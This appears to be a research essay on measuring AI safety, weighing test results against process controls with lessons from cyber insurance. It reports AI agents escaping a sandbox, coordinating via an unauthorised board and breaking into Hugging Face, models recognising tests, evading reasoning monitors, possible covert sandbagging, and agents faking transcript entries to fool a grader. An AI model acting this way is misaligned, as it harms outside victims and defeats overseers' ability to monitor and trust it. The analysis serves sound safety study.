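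Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a reassuring but meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached a real target. The rate also depends on how many incidents the filter and the reviewing model would miss. The second scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample.

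A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. That is a large improvement on this test, but zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. At 0.3%, a model that attempted a million such tasks would go beyond its authorised target 3,000 times.

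### When trials don't resemble use

Repeating a test many times is useful only if the trials cover the situations the model will meet. Suppose a developer runs 20 scenarios 500 times each and sees no failures. If the model always fails in some kinds of situation and never in others, repeating a scenario adds no information, so the developer has only 20 trials. Even if the developer chose the scenarios at random, the model could still fail in up to 14% of situations, far above the limit of 3 in 10,000 that the 3/n rule would give for 10,000 independent trials.

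Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. AI systems can face a much wider range of situations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, since an assessor learns less from a test if the model has already been trained on something similar.

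In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling a particular test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not. An assessor who saw only the test would have concluded that the models had become safer in general. Some other kinds of training in the study did carry over to different situations, so a better test score can reflect a broader improvement. An assessor can check by using a second test that the developer didn't train for.

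### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models appear to detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a gauge on a distillation tower works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 90% of tests it recognises, and behaves in the other 10% as it would in use. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, only 300 of them are informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate in use is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the clean record sets no limit on that rate. Nobody can directly measure what share of its tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

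The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But if it recognised more of those tests, similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models behave alike in use.

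AISI's inquiry into the July incident shows that a model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

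AISI (2026) found no reduction in attacks when the model was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had originally attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, this information should have made it attack less often. The model may not have believed what it was told, but a model that wrongly dismisses warnings about real people is also dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

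Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models attacked less often in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. In separate work, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI considered this encouraging but couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

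A failure in a test is usually stronger evidence than a pass. If a model attacks strangers in a fifth of its runs, an assessor learns that it can do so and sometimes will. A test with no attacks could mean that the model is safe, that the test never included a situation that would prompt an attack, or that the model recognised it was being tested.

### Testing whether a model could cause harm

Developers can try to avoid some of these problems by testing whether a model can cause serious harm instead of whether it chooses to. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could do severe damage only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It then argued from tests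 on substitute tasks that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the openness of the argument but disputes the claim that severe harm requires skill at concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure involved concealment. A model could therefore show no skill at stealth in any test and still cause a disaster by making one bad change to an important system.

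Tests of ability are also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra deliberately and covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Even sound results soon go out of date. The external reviewers point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence DeepMind relied on, so a safety case should specify what evidence would invalidate it. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6.2 only 75 days after its report on GPT-6 Astra. Three million clean trials of the older model would be evidence about the newer one only if an assessor had good reason to think nothing relevant had changed.

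## Does evidence about controls carry over to AI?

An assessor who can't get enough informative trials from a model can still look at how its developer works. At a company that builds AI models, an outsider can check for six main process controls:

- a published safety framework, which sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them
- tests of each model before release
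- monitoring and logging of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser
- protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- incident reporting
- outside audit

Some of these controls resemble items on a cyber insurer's form, and logging is on both lists. Marsh McLennan could compare its clients' answers with their claims, but nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

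### What made controls informative in cyber insurance

Insurers could learn something from a yes-or-no answer about a control because three conditions held. They had many similar organisations to compare. They had records of losses, because policyholders have to report an incident to get paid. For the controls with the best evidence, engineers also knew which cause of loss the control blocked and how. For example, a patch closes the flaw that an attacker would have used.

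Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which is too few to meet the first condition. Suppose there were as many as 20, that ten of them had a certain control, and that it halved the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. The 20 companies would average 1.5 incidents a year in total. An analyst would need about 75 incidents to have a good chance of telling this effect from luck, which would take 50 years. Coalition's customers have that many in under three weeks. The models would also change many times in 50 years, so early incidents would be poor evidence about later models. Far more companies use AI agents than build the models, so insurers may eventually be able to compare the companies that use them.

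Recorded losses are also scarce. A cyber insurance claim has a date and a sum of money, but AI developers have no agreed definition of an incident. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't define the severe harm it was meant to rule out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore set its own threshold: a single event that costs over $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. Counts of smaller incidents are open to detection bias, because a developer that searches its agents' records will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't.

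### Which controls block a known cause

Controls differ in whether they block a known cause of harm. Some are ordinary security measures, while others are meant to prevent harmful behaviour by the model itself.

Protecting model weights is ordinary security, because a thief has to get into the developer's network and copy some very large files. MFA, fast patching and limits on administrator rights make this harder for the same reasons as at any other company. But the size of the benefit probably won't carry over, because most of Coalition's customers are small businesses that criminals attack for money, whereas a leading AI model might attract a foreign intelligence service. Theft is also hard to observe, since copying the files leaves the originals in place. Even perfectly protecting the weights doesn't affect what a model does when its own developer runs it.

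Developers also run risky tests of models in a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to the internet or the company's other systems. The logic is the same as for closing unneeded routes into a network, but the insurance data cover break-in attempts by outsiders and include no cases of thousands of capable agents trying to escape a network from inside.

Monitoring can target either problem. Security software watches for unusual traffic and logins, and basic logging had a signal strength of about 2 among Marsh McLennan's clients. Developers also use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads another's written reasoning as it works and flags signs of cheating or sabotage. A monitor that reads a plan could raise an alarm before the agent carries it out, so this control could plausibly act on the cause of an incident. It works only if the model writes its plans down, and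 insurance data cannot show how often models do.

Testing a model before release prevents harm only if the tests reveal the dangerous behaviour and the company then fixes the model or withholds it. Tests may miss rare failures, and they may miss dangerous behaviour in models that can detect when they are being tested. A checklist can record that testing took place, but not whether a bad result would have changed the decision to release.

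A published safety framework is even further removed from any particular cause of harm. Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that all the frontier AI companies had published one, so they can't be compared with frontier companies that lack one. None of the companies described in detail a structured method for identifying hazards, though Mylius found that some mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting. Some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed one of the original thresholds, which could be sensible learning or a way to avoid the consequences.

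Incident reporting can't prevent the incident that a company reports, though it may help others avoid similar ones. An outside audit can prevent harm if the auditor finds a fault and the company has to fix it. The pollution experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that audits can work when the auditor doesn't depend on the company and someone rechecks the readings. Audits of how AI developers manage safety as organisations are still uncommon.

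### Evidence about the model and evidence about the company

Although most of these controls have little statistical support, DeepMind's external reviewers argue against ignoring them and concentrating on the model. They distinguish product assurance, which relies on evidence about the model, from assurance about the developer's processes and organisation. They judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. In their view, test results alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm.

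The reviewers point out that aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices never treat product testing as sufficient. This is only limited evidence that process controls prevent accidents, because an industry can follow a custom for decades without establishing that it works, as aviation has with its software standard.

The gaps that the reviewers found in DeepMind's case are a better argument. A test result applies to a particular set-up, but DeepMind didn't say whether its claim covered the bare model or the model with tools, memory and guardrails. It also limited the claim to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Even a perfect test of one set-up can't establish that staff will use that set-up, so an assessor also needs evidence about the company.

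Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that evidence of good process can be just as misleading. An organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster through those same processes. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented damage to seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the organisation became more willing to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without dishonesty, and the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

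Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind such failures, and find signs of all of them at AI companies:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. It results from ordinary division of labour and layers of management, and doesn't require anyone to hide anything.
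- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

Relying on a short record of success is dangerous. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

Barkett and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, as their example of eroded oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis and certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where developers write the safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results themselves.

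In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the same aircraft, the 737 MAX, to criticise reliance on product evidence. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the risk comes from how the parts interact. This supports looking at the whole organisation, but they also dismiss some AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which companies perform without considering how these would improve safety.

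Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases can't establish how often completed processes fail. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so the sample contains no organisations that followed similar processes for decades without an accident. The three cases would look the same whether 10% or 90% of such organisations ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues also accept that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. Because repeated revisions of safety policies could be a sign of either drift or learning, they suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or moves by competitors, which would point to drift.

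Their own recommendations are mostly process controls. They want safety teams that can stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, written responses to safety objections, and outside evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. An outsider could check for each of these controls. They determine who can act on a warning, which a list of tests and policies leaves out.

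### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Around 95% of the agents involved were running on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents reached limited internal data at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

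OpenAI had most of the controls an outsider would have looked for. The table combines information from the technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Control | What a checklist would have recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | The break-in happened during a test of dangerous abilities, which such frameworks rely on |
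| Tests before release | Yes | The tests gave the agents their opportunity, and the main model was never due for release |
| Isolated test environment | Yes, and OpenAI had tested it | The agents got out through previously unknown flaws |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Yes | It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests |
| Security alerts | Yes | Two alerts before the break-in led to only a short interruption |
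| Incident response plan | Yes | Leaders of the response didn't know about important earlier warnings |

A checklist would probably also have recorded that OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) assigned that committee to oversee the review.

One incident can't establish whether these controls lower risk, just as At-Bay's figure for Akira's victims couldn't establish whether EDR does. But an assessor can use the case to examine why each control failed.

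Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity tests and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that the tests could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were communicating again the next day.

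Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, after another internal alert.

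This sequence fits what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. People at OpenAI knew of the unauthorised communication about six weeks before the attack, but the people who dealt with the July 5 alert did not. The sequence is weaker evidence of production pressure. OpenAI may have restarted the tests quickly because it was in a hurry, or because staff believed they had fixed the problem.

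According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its models' alignment had failed as much as its security. A cyber insurer would recognise the security failures, because ordinary companies also overlook alerts and leave gaps in their monitoring. The agents' behaviour is harder to relate to insurance evidence. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

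The choice of test also contributed. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, the test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. An assessor could therefore have known that many agents would have no legitimate way to succeed, but would have found it much harder to predict that they would respond by attacking another company.

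### What better questions would have revealed

A more detailed checklist would have exposed some of the weaknesses. If an assessor had asked which agents ran without monitoring, the correct answer would have included these tests. But whoever fills in the form has to know about the gap, as with Change Healthcare's unprotected portal. An emergency drill might have shown that warnings didn't reach the right people. No questionnaire could have revealed security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, but an assessor could have asked what would stop the agents if the isolation failed.

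OpenAI later tested what the missing safeguards might have done. Its agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for its public products. Cyber insurers never get this kind of evidence. A developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard, so differences in management can't explain the result, and the developer doesn't have to wait for dozens of companies to suffer losses. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test after the incident, so the effect could be smaller in other situations.

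Gaps in coverage can also reduce the benefit, as they do for MFA. If all runs were equally risky and a safeguard that cuts risk 100-fold covered 95% of them, total risk would fall only about 17-fold. At OpenAI, the uncovered runs included tests of how well persistent agents with reduced safeguards could hack, and these were probably riskier than average.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate deserves less weight because OpenAI made it after learning what had happened and using that knowledge to improve its monitors for the investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July.

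Even the records of what agents did were not fully reliable. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed contained false entries that agents had created while looking for ways to fool an automatic grader. The examples it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Asking whether a developer keeps logs would not reveal either problem.

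METR's investigation is also a test of what outside scrutiny can achieve. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they corrected and expanded their findings as the company gave them more data. They could describe the agents' behaviour in far more detail than a checklist would allow. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the agreed scope excluded whether its safeguards were effective. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to record which safeguards were active, which would at least let outsiders compare cases.

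OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that in some judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that risk.

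### Which controls can stand in for measured outcomes

A control can replace outcome assessment if its presence is such good evidence of low risk that measuring outcomes would add little. It can supplement outcome assessment if it provides information that tests lack. Otherwise, it can only accompany outcome assessment, which means an assessor may reasonably require it but shouldn't lower their estimate of the risk because of it.

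| Control | Role | A useful question for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Can replace outcomes for theft, but not for model behaviour | Could hired attackers reach the weights? |
| Monitoring and logging of agents | Supplements | Which runs are uncovered, and can agents alter the records? |
| Incident reporting | Supplements | Who decides what counts as an incident? |
| Outside audit | Supplements if the auditor is independent and can test controls; otherwise accompanies | Who sets the scope and can edit the report? |
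| Tests before release | Accompanies if the assessor knows only that tests took place | What were the results, and with which safeguards? |
| Published safety framework | Accompanies | Which decisions has it changed? |

An assessor can check how well a developer protects its model weights instead of measuring how often weights are stolen, partly because thefts are too rare to give a useful rate and a developer may not notice one. Security engineers also understand how thieves get into networks, and an assessor can hire people to try to break in. If they fail, that is only limited evidence that the weights are safe, because a government's hackers may have more time and skill.

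The case for monitoring is stronger than for the other behaviour controls because developers can measure its effect. They can plant examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches, or send a practice alert and time how long staff take to stop the agents. After the break-in, OpenAI began expecting staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outsider could test whether staff do this, and the test would come close to measuring an outcome, much like a test of restoring a system from a backup.

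Incident reports provide outcome data, but a long list may mean either that a developer's models are dangerous or that the company looks hard for incidents and reports them honestly. If assessors simply penalise the developer with the most reports, they give every developer a reason to report less.

Test results are a form of outcome assessment, so they have the same limits when harms are rare or when models recognise a test. The existence of a testing programme is much weaker evidence than its results, because the break-in began in OpenAI's testing programme.

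A safety framework would deserve more weight if its developer could show that the framework had delayed a release or stopped a training run. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the break-in, which is evidence that the company can stop work even at considerable cost. A similar pause before an incident would be better evidence that its framework can prevent one.

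## What data would show whether AI controls work?

One company's decision to pause is a single case, so it cannot establish that a control lowers the rate of incidents. Researchers have to compare how often incidents occur with and without the control, and they need more cases when incidents are rarer.

### How many cases a study needs

In the worked example based on MFA, 1.77% of firms without the control had an incident in a year, compared with 1.23% of firms with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of firms they need in each group is:

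n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5%, and 0.84 from the 80%. The formula gives about 7,900 firms in each group, or nearly 16,000 in total, with about 240 incidents among them.

Coalition has enough customers to reach that number in a year, but the formula assumes that the two groups are the same size. If 90% of firms have the control, the total rises to about 50,000 because so few firms are left without it. The formula also assumes that firms were assigned the control at random. If they chose whether to adopt it, confounding could still look like an effect of the control, even in a study this large.

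Even 20 frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, would need about 800 years to accumulate 16,000 company-years. Researchers therefore have to count something more numerous, such as firms that use AI, deployments (one agent set up for one job at one firm) or single runs of a model. The rates in this table are invented, except for the first row.

| What the study counts | Rate without the control | Rate with it | Number needed in each group |
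|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, over a year | 1.77% | 1.23% | 7,900 |
| Deployments, over six months | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Runs of a test that often goes wrong | 20% | 10% | 200 |
| Runs of a test that rarely goes wrong | 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 |

Test runs are the easiest data to collect, because a developer can repeat a test as often as its budget allows, but they are also the least direct evidence about real losses.

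### What the new laws make public

Three US states now have laws for frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to align with California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three that requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

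The table summarises SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed version, which may differ in detail from the signed law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with the developer's name | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit report |
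| Confidential | Incident reports, due within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incident reports are due within 72 hours | The same as New York |

New York will publish a yearly summary of incidents from January 2028, and Illinois from January 2029. Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will know which controls each developer has but won't be able to link incidents to developers.

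State officials will have both kinds of information and could match them. California's officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the reports may not contain enough to be useful. All three laws require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. None requires a report to list the controls that were active at the time. The laws also don't require information about how much the developer was using the model, so officials can't turn the number of incidents into a rate.

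There may also be very few reports. An incident counts only if it causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk does harm, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack by about 700 agents, did not meet its threshold. If an attack like that doesn't count, a state could record no incidents for years, whatever controls developers use.

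A developer may also not follow its published framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to publish risk assessments. A researcher who relied on the commitment alone would have recorded that control as present.

Illinois's audits should provide better information. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so a developer could pass it in a year with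 many incidents. Every large developer becomes subject to audits at the same time, so researchers won't have a similar unaudited group for comparison.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

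In November 2026 California proposed wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development and use. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited outside systems. Dozens of reports would help, especially if each recorded which controls were active, whether they covered the run, and how long staff took to respond. California has also passed laws to set up independent organisations that verify AI safety and to create a registry of AI auditors. Either could help collect these records in a common format.

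### What insurance could add

Insurers can calculate the rates that the state laws leave out, because they know how many policyholders they have, which controls each one reported and which policyholders made a claim. To study AI agents, an insurer would also need to ask how many agents a firm runs, what they can do without approval, what share of their actions a monitor covers and who can stop them.

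The main problem at first will be too few claims. Hanson and Straub (2026), in *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy*, cite US regulators' count of 38,496 cyber claims that insurers closed in 2024, with or without payment. An AI insurer with 500 policyholders and a 2% claim rate would get ten claims a year, so it would take 24 years to collect 240. Several insurers could get there sooner by pooling their records, if they asked the same questions and defined an incident in the same way. Exclusions would slow them down, because a firm has little reason to report an incident that its policy doesn't cover.

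Certificates tied to insurance, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, could make applicants' answers more reliable. Hanson and Straub note that cyber insurers often have to trust what applicants tell them. But if an insurer covers only certified firms, it has no uncertified policyholders to compare them with. If it covers both groups on different terms, the comparison will have the same weakness as the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials. An insurer could avoid both problems by offering every applicant the same policy and paying to certify a randomly chosen half.

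### Why cyber insurers have learned so little from claims

Cyber insurers have far more claims than a study would need, but they often don't know which missing control led to which loss. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to lawyers, based on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 cyberattack investigators and 16 insurance professionals.

After a cyberattack, the victim usually calls a hotline its insurer arranged, and a law firm typically answers. The lawyer often hires the investigators, because US courts may then treat their findings as confidential legal work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) say in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that this supposed confidentiality is partly why lawyers now dominate the response to breaches.

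Courts don't always accept the argument. After a judge ordered the release of a report on a breach at the bank Capital One, some lawyers began telling investigators not to write reports at all. One lawyer told Woods and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now don't. Most of the lawyers they spoke to discouraged formal reports, and some edited the ones they got. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

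As a result, one of the largest US cyber insurers receives an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. If that were typical, insurers would have received reports for fewer than 2,000 of the claims they closed in 2024. Most insurers accepted the secrecy because they also pay when a victim loses a lawsuit. A minority of underwriters objected strongly that it kept them from learning which controls work. The people interviewed disagreed about whether the secrecy did any harm, and interviews can't measure how much knowledge is lost.

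AI developers and their customers have the same reason to avoid written findings. If an agent damages another company's systems, a report that a monitor wasn't covering the agent would help the other company in court. An agent's transcript often exists before anyone calls a lawyer, which gives investigators of AI incidents an advantage, but the firm still has to keep the transcript and agree to share it.

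Woods and colleagues suggest several remedies. Insurers could ask for written reports on small incidents that are unlikely to reach court. Lawmakers could protect investigators' reports from use in lawsuits while requiring victims to record and share specific facts. Governments could also pay for investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents. However, legal protection for the reports would make it harder for people to win compensation when a firm had mishandled their data.

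### Experiments that switch a control on and off

Researchers can run their own experiments without waiting for claims or persuading lawyers to release reports. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test controls for teams of AI agents. Earlier work had found that a team could behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested it on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because treating the minimum of 27 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The safety score was the share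 of sepsis cases the program caught.

The researchers compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents. They used five Claude models, assigned the set-ups at random and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's average score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

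The researchers then added controls to the teams. A safety lead was one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. A safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives each set-up's average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to build a program that recommended news articles, and the safety score fell as the program recommended more misinformation.

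| | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both | +32 | +9 |
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |

Only the two controls together worked fairly reliably. On the sepsis task, the effect of a safety lead alone ranged from a gain of 79 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of about one point with Claude Opus 4.1. Group chats and several kinds of review, including safety-focused ones, did not reliably help. Yet an assessor with a checklist might well have credited a team for having its agents review each other's work.

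The transcripts suggest that the safety lead helped because agents in ordinary teams tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing sepsis cases. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall effects. On the news task, the behaviours didn't clearly account for any control's benefit.

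The safety score in this experiment partly reflects how the agents chose between safety and cost, so a higher score isn't the same as fewer accidents. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis. The study also used only Claude models, and its 30 runs per set-up are enough to detect only large effects. Sepsis scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, so a comparison within one model could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 460 runs of each set-up.

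Even so, random assignment makes these results better causal evidence than any of the comparisons of insured firms.

### A feasible study

An insurer or a supplier of AI agents could recruit ordinary businesses for a randomized trial in which their agents do real work, such as sending emails, changing records or making payments.

- The unit would be one deployment, such as the agent that handles refunds at one retailer.
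- The control would be a monitor that checks each planned action against the agent's written permissions and pauses anything outside them until a person approves it.
- The outcome would be an unauthorised action that took effect within six months, such as a payment that nobody had allowed.
- For comparison, a lottery would decide which firms got the monitor immediately and which got it six months later.

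Suppose that 2% of deployments without the monitor have such an incident, and that the monitor halves the rate. The formula gives about 2,300 deployments in each group. But deployments at the same firm share managers and software, so ten at one firm provide less information than ten at separate firms. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

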